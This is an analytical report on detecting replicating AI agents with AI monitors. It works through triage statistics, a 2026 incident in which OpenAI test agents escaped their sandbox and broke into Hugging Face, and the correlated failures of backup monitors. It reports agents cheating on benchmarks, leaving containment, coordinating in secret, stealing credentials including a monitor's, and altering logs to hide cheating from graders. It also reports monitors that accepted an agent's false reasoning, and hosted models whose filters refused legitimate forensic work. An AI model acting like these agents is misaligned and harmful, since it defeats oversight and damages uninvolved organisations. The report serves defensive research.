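Human analysts should find 100 copies of a replicating agent more easily than 100 unrelated intruders, because the copies have a common origin and finding one may reveal a file, key or pattern of behaviour that leads to others. A team that read 194 random alerts would have about an 85 per cent chance of reading at least one true alert. If the analysts recognised it and the copies had enough in common, an ordinary search might find most of the other copies.

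But this works only after the agent has spread. When the network contains just one hostile copy, the team has about a 2 per cent chance of reading its alert. With AI triage, there is a 94 per cent chance that the copy triggers the detector and that triage passes its alert to analysts, who would have about 100 alerts to read. AI triage is therefore most valuable at the beginning of an outbreak, when there is least to clean up.

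The number of workloads also makes a big difference. A company with 5,000 workloads and the same detector would get about five false alerts from each screening. One analyst could read them in two and a half hours, so the company could do without AI triage.

### Whether AI triage is that accurate

The assumed rates of 95 per cent and 1 per cent are close to the best results to date and much better than typical ones. The table applies several measured rates to the same 10,099 alerts, treating each attack as one alert.

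| Who does the triage | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | True alerts discarded | Alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor, as assumed above | 95% | 1% | 5 | 194 |
| Language model in Canale's simulation | 56–69% | 10% | 31–44 | About 1,060 |
| AIDA, tested by Tsegai and colleagues | 96.9% | 1.2% | 3 | About 210 |
| Experienced human analysts, from *SIR-Bench* | 85–90% | 20–30% | 10–15 | 2,100–3,100 |

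*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity on a test network, and let them search the surrounding logs. The agents used five common ways of organising their reasoning and, depending on the method, missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the alerts caused by attacks. The paper then introduces AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It used the same underlying model and missed 3.1 per cent, so most of the earlier misses came from how the agents investigated rather than from limits in what the model could understand.

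Attacks caused 18 per cent of the test's alerts, compared with 1 per cent in the provider example, which made the test easier than a real network. A
 script that kept only the alerts from two rules that flag failed web requests would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8 per cent) with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known in advance which rules to keep, and on many networks harmless visitors regularly cause failed web requests. Still, the test is better evidence about how AI agents should investigate alerts than about whether detection needs them.

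Smaller tests can't settle the question either. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, kept 48 of 50 true alerts and rejected all 50 false ones. On a second set it kept four of five true alerts. A model that wrongly keeps up to about 6 per cent of false alerts could plausibly still reject all 50 in a test. At that rate the provider's analysts would receive 600 false alerts instead of 100 and need about 350 hours instead of 97.

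People also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true alerts and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false ones. If these figures hold for a team reading 10,000 alerts, the analysts would discard 10 to 15 of the 99 true ones, compared with five for the assumed AI monitor. The human and AI figures come from different alerts, so they don't show which is better, but the AI monitor may discard fewer true alerts than people would by themselves.

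### Reducing the alerts before anyone reads them

Defenders can also improve the detector instead of adding more human or AI readers. Canale's simulation combined weak signals into a risk score for each person, machine or program. If the current risk is *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, the new risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). The simulation gave lower weights to rules that fired often.

Suppose a machine receives an unexpectedly large file (weight 0.4), somebody logs in to it with a password stolen elsewhere (0.5), and it starts scanning neighbouring machines (0.4). No single event reaches the alert threshold of 0.7, but together they give a risk of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.82, which an analyst can check by hand.

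Signatures alone detected 73 per cent of the simulated attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. Combined scores detected 49 per cent with no more than ten false alarms a day. A version that also passed risk between linked machines and accounts, using rules tuned to the network, detected 65 per cent with no more than one false alarm a day. None of these methods used a language model.

These scores have two weaknesses. First, the risk halves every six hours so that old suspicions don't accumulate forever. If the same three events happened 12 hours apart, the risk would reach only about 0.55 and the machine would never trigger an alert. An agent that takes a day or more over each copy might stay below the threshold without trying to. Second, when Canale made the network ten times larger without allowing more false alarms, the share of attacks found fell by half. Better scoring lets analysts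 keep up with larger networks, but not with very large ones.

The simulation probably overstates how well all these methods work, since it recorded every layer of the network and none of its scenarios involved a replicating agent. Triage can also use learned systems that are simpler than language models. *CORTEX* describes two, AACT and ALERTPRO, which learn from analysts' past decisions or from the context of each alert. Their developers report that they reduce analysts' work while missing few attacks. These systems would still be AI monitors, with the same risk of discarding a true alert before anyone sees it, but they would need less computation to run on every alert.

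### Practitioners who think AI worms change little

Many people who defend networks are less impressed by AI worms than the researchers who build them. For its article *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, TechTarget asked three security and technology executives about Guan and colleagues' worm. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet said that AI worms were not a new category of risk because they exploit familiar weaknesses, such as networks without internal barriers and poor control of passwords. He expected attackers to use AI for parts of an attack, such as finding targets or writing deceptive emails, before they used a worm like Guan and colleagues'. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security said that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation", and advised companies not to spend money on products marketed as protection against AI malware.

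All three executives work for companies that sell security or software tools, but this advice hardly serves their interests. It also fits the experiments. Guan and colleagues' agent got in through known flaws, weak passwords and bad configurations, and a company that fixed these would leave it far fewer machines to spread to. Each closed route lowers the number of copies an agent makes per day, which gives defenders more time to find each copy. Axelsson's paper shows that alerts outnumbered analysts long before AI worms existed, so AI worms did not create the need for triage.

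Horwitz also argued that spreading would be harder in real networks than in a laboratory, because real networks have old systems, inconsistent settings and only partial monitoring. These conditions also make copies harder to find. An old server that nobody monitors may be difficult for an agent to use, but a copy that does run there could stay for months.

The practitioners' case is weakest for computers that nobody defends. Papernot points out in the eNCA interview that a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop was once safe because no skilled attacker would spend time on it. An agent that works without pay can attack these targets and use their computers to reach others. Companies that follow Wilkes's advice would be fairly well protected, but the agent could persist elsewhere. AI monitors wouldn't help the coffee shop much either, since nobody there collects the telemetry they need.

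### Which stages need AI

The need for AI differs a great deal between the stages of a response.

| Stage | Need for AI | Who or what can do it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Convenient in most cases | Rules, anomaly detection, combined risk scores and searches for model files |
| Triage | Indispensable in very large networks; convenient in small ones | Analysts, if there are only dozens of alerts a day |
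| Attribute | Convenient | Analysts with good logs and inventories |
| Decide | Not needed | People, using rules agreed in advance if the agent spreads quickly |
| Act | Not needed | Ordinary scripts that disconnect machines and cancel keys |
| Check that nothing remains | Convenient | File searches, network records and rebuilding machines from clean images |

Detection could depend more on AI if agents learn to hide. The older tools work as long as a copy does something unusual, such as scanning other machines on the network or storing a model where none belongs. They might miss a copy that uses a hosted model and a stolen identity and does only what an ordinary office agent does. Catching it would require noticing that the work made no sense for that account, and no team of people could read enough logs to do this for thousands of agents.

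Very large networks already have little choice but to use AI for triage, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did in the July 2026 intrusion. A provider could reduce its dependence on AI by improving its risk scores or by having people read a random sample of discarded alerts. Sampling can estimate how often the monitor is wrong, but it is a poor way to recover the true alerts that the monitor discarded. If the AI monitor in the provider example discards five true alerts and 9,900 false ones, analysts who read 200 of the discarded alerts have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the five.

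AI mainly saves time in attribution. An analyst can trace one copy by hand, and if the copies share an account or a file, that work covers many of them. If every copy uses different accounts and tools, people would have to repeat the investigation for each one, and doing without AI would be much harder. The same applies to checking for remaining copies, except that a company can rebuild a suspicious machine without deciding whether a copy is there. A script can cancel a key or disconnect a machine in a few seconds, and using a language model would only make this slower.

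## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test of AI-assisted detection

Nearly all the evidence on how well AI monitors find intruders comes from simulations and test networks. An exception came in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face relied on language models both to notice the intrusion and to work out what the agents had done. OpenAI's own tools had raised an alert about similar activity two weeks earlier.

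### An intrusion without self-replication

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well two of its models could attack software, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents left their closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages, and many turned to Hugging Face for material that might help them cheat on the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

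The agents did not replicate themselves during the intrusion. The models kept running on OpenAI's servers, and the agents controlled Hugging Face's machines remotely. They left behind a short script that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results. If OpenAI had ended the evaluation, the script would have kept checking for commands, but no agent would have been there to write them. The number of agents involved grew only because OpenAI launched more test runs on 10 and 11 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

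One part of the intrusion came closer to replication. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the agents used a stolen credential to start programs across 11 servers, set up to return after someone deleted individual copies. That makes cleanup harder, as with a botnet, but neither company has reported that these programs contained a model or a harness.

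In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asks how the incident differs, in terms of criminal liability, from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. The two may be similar in that respect, but they differ greatly in how they could be contained. The Morris worm ran on the machines it infected, while OpenAI could have stopped all of its agents without anyone else's help.

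The agents could have started to replicate by copying their own weights to another machine, but nobody has reported that they did. OpenAI lists only credentials, source code and data as taken, and the largest file it gives a size for is 731 megabytes, far too small to hold even a compact model with nine billion weights. This evidence is good for Hugging Face's side of the incident but somewhat weaker for OpenAI's, because agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, a period that METR and Redwood did not examine.

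### What each company noticed, and when

All three of OpenAI's main alerts fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI tool flagged agents probing the research network for open ports | Responders investigated and judged that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after agents had overloaded the package server | OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed the tests on 7 July |
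| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's AI tools connected signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI tool flagged unusual calls to identity services | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies linked their investigations |
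| 29 July | OpenAI found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family | OpenAI shut it down |

The agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July but took three more days to get into Hugging Face. They first extracted secrets from it at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, so the agents were inside for about 58 hours.

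When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July only as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Once each company knew that the other had relevant records, they identified whose agents were responsible by comparing a few of them.

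The late discovery of the last checkpoint shows how hard it is to check that nothing remains. OpenAI owned the machines, had the right to inspect them and had reported all workloads from that model family shut down by 23 July. It still didn't find the last checkpoint, which received little traffic, until 29 July.

### Alerts that led to the wrong decision

OpenAI had warnings well before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the responders found the message board again and saw that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. They traced this activity to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. The failure was in deciding what to do after detection, so a better detector would not have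 helped.

The decision is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so anyone monitoring that network would have learned to expect port probing. But the responders also knew that the agents were using a package server to move around the network, which was not part of the exercise.

Poor communication was part of the problem on 5 July. Responders found an administrator account and plug-ins that the agents had created, took the server offline, and rebuilt it with the known flaws blocked. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realize at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a matter of flaws in a server rather than a group of agents that kept looking for ways out. The tests resumed, and within about a day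 agents had found a different way out through the same software.

METR later established that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI failed to detect this until 19 July, and noticed then only because agents in later runs were attacking its own systems.

OpenAI had mainly applied its AI monitors, which read models' reasoning, to its staff's use of coding agents rather than to research runs. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents often wrote out their plans to cheat, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. The responders on 27 June did not stop the run, and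 OpenAI has since tightened its rules for pausing runs.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine that hosted the package server. They had regained administrator access that day with signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's files, so the earlier agents did not need to still be running.

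This account of OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood did not assess how well the company detected or investigated the incident.

### What AI did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to triage security records. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to correlating the signals that the model picked out. Canale's simulation combines risk scores in much the same way.

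The system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Hugging Face regards this as a serious mistake. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) attributes the error to the security system's own assessment of severity. If so, this was a failure of judgement after detection, like OpenAI's on 27 June, but made by software.

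The delay mattered because the agents moved quickly. They ran their first command inside Hugging Face at 16:07 UTC on the Saturday and had administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A responder paged that evening might have confined them to a few machines, but one who read the alert on Monday morning would have been far too late to do that. Hugging Face has since arranged for severe alerts to page somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

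AI saved the most time in the investigation. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At one minute per action, one person would need 293 hours to read the log, and a team of ten would need almost four working days. Hugging Face's analysis agents reconstructed the timeline in hours. They also listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

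The list of stolen credentials was probably the most useful result for containment, because any that Hugging Face failed to replace could have let the intruders back in. The intruders had split, compressed and encrypted the stolen data, so an ordinary text search found only a fraction of it. A language model helped work out the encoding, and ZenML reports that investigators then found about four times as many stolen secrets as before.

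Hugging Face also had some luck. While stopping the attack, its staff recovered many of the agents' own logs from a hacked machine at another company, which the intruders had used as their base. Without those logs, even a very good model would have had less to analyse.

Analysis agents also make mistakes. When METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts from the incident, one of their analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Hugging Face could at least check its reconstruction against its own platform's records, a partly independent source.

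### Hosted models that refused the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by other companies. ZenML identifies two of them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. METR and Redwood encountered similar filters while working on OpenAI's premises, until OpenAI lifted them.

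Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the copying in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the log and the live passwords in it inside the company. That mattered more than anyone realised at the time, because sending the log to an OpenAI model would have given the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

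A filter that reads only the request can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers, because a request to decode a malicious program looks much the same whoever sends it. Providers can instead check who is asking. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models, but only after the intrusion. A company that applies for such access during an outbreak has to wait for approval while the agent spreads, and it must still be willing to send its logs to the provider.

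Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is sound, but some organisations will find it harder to follow. Hugging Face runs models as part of its business and already had suitable processors and staff. A hospital would probably have to pay a security firm to keep such a model ready.

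The triage system had flagged the intrusion before the lockout, which therefore hindered the investigation but not the detection. If a provider's filters blocked a triage model, the harm would be greater because the alerts would stop.

### Intrusions that the victims did not notice

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing. Neither had noticed the activity, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out.

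These intrusions were less conspicuous than the one at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents attacked together. Each involved one agent at a time, using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic doesn't say whether the victims used AI monitors, so the comparison can't show that such monitors explain the different outcomes. But a replicating agent that spreads through poorly defended machines would more closely resemble Anthropic's cases, at least while it had few copies.

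Automated detection did work in one of these incidents, but too slowly. A Claude model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

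In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that its first AI-assisted search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the search had left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding any further case as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 153,000 hours to review the 9.2 million, so Anthropic could hardly have done this without AI.

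The assessment also revised Anthropic's first explanation, that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models were too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When it tested new monitors on the three original incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. This result is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught its agents in time.

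### How much one case can show

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, concludes that the incident tested the common argument that people will have plenty of AI of their own to counter a rogue AI, and that this idea "came up short". This seems too harsh on the AI monitors, since OpenAI had hardly any on the runs that mattered and Hugging Face's did find the intruders. Albergotti is right that AI did not prevent the damage, but most of the lost time came from missing monitors and poor decisions about alerts.

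The case is also weak evidence that Hugging Face needed AI to detect the intrusion. The agents were noisy. For example, they registered devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times, and a fixed rule that counted new devices could have raised an alert. Nobody has tested what the company's older tools would have found alone. AI was much harder to replace in the investigation, where it decoded the hidden data and saved days of reading.

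It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to the containment. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators that METR and Redwood had identified, ended early on 12 July for reasons the two organizations could not establish. The attack had therefore weakened considerably before Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. A self-replicating agent would not have stopped because someone else's test run ended, and cutting off its access to one company would not have affected its copies elsewhere.

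In this case, trained responders had an accurate alert, found the cause and let the activity continue. One case shows that this kind of failure happens, but it isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. If the alert of 27 June had concerned one copy of an agent whose copies doubled in number every three days, there would have been about 160 copies by 19 July. During the first 11 of those 22 days, before the escape that led to Hugging Face, OpenAI could have ended the activity by stopping the test, without a better monitor.

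## How AI monitors can miss a spreading agent

The monitors at OpenAI and Hugging Face did raise alerts, but there are five ways a monitor can fail to raise one. It can encounter behaviour unlike anything it has seen, accept as true text written by the agent it is watching, come under that agent's control, be unavailable when defenders need it, or miss the same copies as its backup monitors. This last problem, shared failure, needs the most attention because the usual answer to the other four is to add another monitor, which doesn't help if it misses the same copies.

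### Unfamiliar behaviour

An AI monitor judges activity partly by how closely that activity resembles its training data. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) notes that learned detectors get worse as the data diverge from what they were trained on, which happens over time and from one network to the next. Replicating agents are an extreme case, since researchers have so far measured them only on test networks.

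*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five language models on machine logs in which an intruder moved from one machine to another 19 times. The models found between one and seven of these moves. An agent that spreads by breaking in has to make such a move for every machine it takes, so missing most of them is a poor result for containment. But the models date from 2025, and in simpler logs that the researchers recorded themselves, Google's two Gemini models found all five moves. When the models only had to decide whether a stretch of logs contained an attack, all five models recognised every attack, but the Gemini models also flagged about 80 per cent of the harmless stretches.

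### Text that the watched agent wrote

Much of what an AI monitor reads comes from the agent, including file names, comments in code, messages and sometimes its written reasoning. Unlike a rule that counts outgoing connections, a language model takes the agent's explanations into account. This helps it recognise authorised work, but a false explanation can also change its verdict. The explanation need not be a deliberate deception. In Anthropic's PyPI case, monitors missed the attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

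Some agents try to deceive the software that checks them. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Preventing agents from accessing those logs is probably the most important safeguard against such tampering.

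Defenders can test whether a monitor missed the activity because of the agent's own text or because the behaviour was unfamiliar by removing that text from the record and running the monitor again. If the monitor now flags the activity, the text caused the miss; otherwise the cause is the unfamiliar behaviour, and better records won't help. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

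### Compromised and unavailable monitors

A compromised monitor keeps running and reporting, but the agent controls its inputs, its assessments or where its alerts go. Monitors are attractive targets because they need access to records from the whole network. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included some belonging to a monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises defenders to assume that models may attack the control environment, and to use several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Without a second control, a compromised monitor is worse than an inaccurate one because it may miss every copy instead of a few per cent, and staff who see no alerts can't tell whether there was nothing to report.

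A monitor can miss a spreading agent because the monitor is unavailable. Its provider may have an outage, or a hosted model may refuse the task, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators. Defenders can also cut off their own monitor. If a hospital disconnects from the internet to stop an agent, it loses any monitor that runs on a security company's servers, while copies of the agent inside the hospital can keep spreading over the internal network.

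The harm from a gap in monitoring depends on how fast the agent spreads. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows by about 8 per cent in an eight-hour gap. If it doubles every 1.9 hours, as it might for Air and colleagues' agent if every copy kept attacking, it grows more than 18-fold. A local model or a set of fixed rules could cover the gap, but the hospital would have to buy the hardware and test the backup in advance.

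### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of copies. If they fail independently, the second catches 95 per cent of what the first missed, and both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. If they tend to miss the same copies, more get past both. Let *p* be the share that each monitor misses and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always miss the same copies. The share that both miss is

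*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the two monitors' misses, which equals *r* times the variance *p*(1 − *p*) when both monitors have the same miss rate. At *r* = 0.5, the total is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or 2.6 per cent, about ten times the rate for independent monitors. Once the first monitor has missed a copy, the second has a 52.5 per cent chance of missing it too.

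Adding a third monitor makes the combined miss rate harder to calculate, because correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the monitors fail together, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. If three monitors each miss 5 per cent of cases and every pair's misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6 per cent. A defender who has measured only the pairs can't tell whether the third monitor catches nine-tenths of the cases the first two both miss or none of them.

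### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had checked extensively.

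The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

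Two programs can share many failures even when the correlation between their failures is low. A program from Irvine failed 97 times and one from Virginia failed 2,297 times, with 94 of those failures on the same tests. The correlation is only about 0.2 because the Virginia program failed so often by itself, but as a backup it would have helped with just three of the Irvine program's 97 failures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean less overlap. Defenders should therefore check how many of one monitor's misses the other catches.

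Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded only that using separate versions might give lower reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

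### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

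These percentages show how often two wrong models agree, so they are not values of *r*. Two monitors that both miss a copy have always given the same wrong verdict. The trend with accuracy is more useful for judging monitors. Suppose newer models halve each monitor's miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of copies that both monitors miss then falls from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent. If the correlation had stayed at 0.3, it would have fallen to 1.7 per cent.

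Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly AI models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also judged. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

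A panel of *k* judges with an average correlation *r* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli's nine judges are worth 2.2. Adding more judges like them could never raise that above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later tested 32 models on the same kind of data and again found about two independent votes.

The table applies the formula to two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of copies, using Kohli's lowest, average and highest correlations. The doubling times apply if the number of copies would double every three days without monitoring and defenders instantly remove every copy that either monitor finds.

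| Correlation between misses | Copies that both miss | Doubling time of the missed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 1,200 days |
| 0.16 | 1.0% | About 300 days |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | About 140 days |
| 0.60 | 3.1% | About 97 days |
| 1 (no gain from the second monitor) | 5% | 60 days |

At the average correlation, the second monitor more than doubles the time the agent needs. This is a useful gain, but far smaller than the 20-fold increase it would give if the monitors were independent.

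These correlations may not carry over to security. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, on questions where people often disagree too. The models may have made the same errors because the questions were hard, although by Kohli's measure difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. The closest evidence from security is more encouraging. Anand and colleagues counted 350 distinct false alarms that came from only one or two of their five models, and 19 that came from four or more.

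Those were false alarms, though. Anand and colleagues did not analyse how misses overlapped, because a model that misses an attack usually leaves no output to compare. They report that the five models together made 18 correct finds among the 19 moves between machines, so all five must have missed at least one move, even if no two models found the same one.

Copies of the same agent also resemble one another, so a monitor's misses may not be spread evenly. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of copies on average might find every copy of 19 agents and none of the twentieth. If the misses of two such monitors had a correlation of 0.5, an agent would have a 2.6 per cent chance of getting past both completely. It would then spread as if nobody were monitoring it, and the doubling times in the table would be far too long.

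### Estimating how many copies nobody found

Missed attacks are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. The figures a security team does have can mislead. Canale warns that a triage model can close most false alarms while also discarding real attacks, and that the share of alerts it closes does not show how many real attacks it discarded.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they can't see, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are already marked. Researchers apply the same method to incomplete registers of people. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two sources, in which the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of cases that appear in both.

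Suppose one monitor finds 80 copies and another finds 70, with 56 in common. The second monitor found 56 of the first one's 80, or 70 per cent. If it also found 70 per cent of all copies, there are 70 / 0.7 = 100 copies in total. The two monitors have found 94 different copies between them, so both have missed six.

Now suppose there are still 100 copies, but the monitors tend to find the same ones, and both find 66 of them. The estimate drops to 80 × 70 / 66, or about 85. Between them the monitors have found 84 copies, so the defenders would conclude that about one remains, when there are really 16. The correlation between the monitors' misses is about 0.55. Correlated monitors therefore miss more copies and lead defenders to underestimate how many were missed.

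This bias is well known in public health. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the method gives too low a figure when a case in one register is more likely to be in the other, and too high a figure when it is less likely. Two sources aren't enough to tell which is happening, but a third can help. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, one pair of sources gave an estimate of 958 breast cancer cases, while the other two pairs gave 814 and 766. A test against the third source confirmed that the first pair was not independent. The researchers combined those two into one source and arrived at about 803. But a third monitor wouldn't help detect the bias if it had the same blind spot as the other two.

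The security researchers Weaver and Collins also used the method in *Fishing for phishes* (2007) to estimate the extent of phishing, in which criminals imitate trusted websites, from two lists of reported sites. Because the lists could favour certain kinds of site, the researchers grouped the sites into scams that behaved alike before counting. The bias may be smaller for malware detectors. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) also has to assume that detectors are independent, but cites evidence that Android detectors are only weakly correlated.

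If defenders remove each copy of the agent as soon as one monitor detects it, the other monitor can't detect that copy, and the overlap between their detections is meaningless. Defenders would have to run both monitors on the same saved telemetry.

### Mixing methods and vendors

Using monitors from different companies is the easiest way to reduce shared failures, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some will remain. The choice of models matters more than their number. Li and colleagues took small panels and replaced at most two strong but redundant models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and made the panels slightly more accurate.

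Adding a different detection method can help more than adding a second AI monitor from another vendor. Suppose an AI monitor misses 5 per cent of copies, and a simple search for model files misses 40 per cent but fails independently of the monitor. Together they miss 2 per cent, whereas two AI monitors that each miss 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 2.6 per cent. Any independent check that finds more than 47.5 per cent of copies would improve detection more than the second AI monitor.

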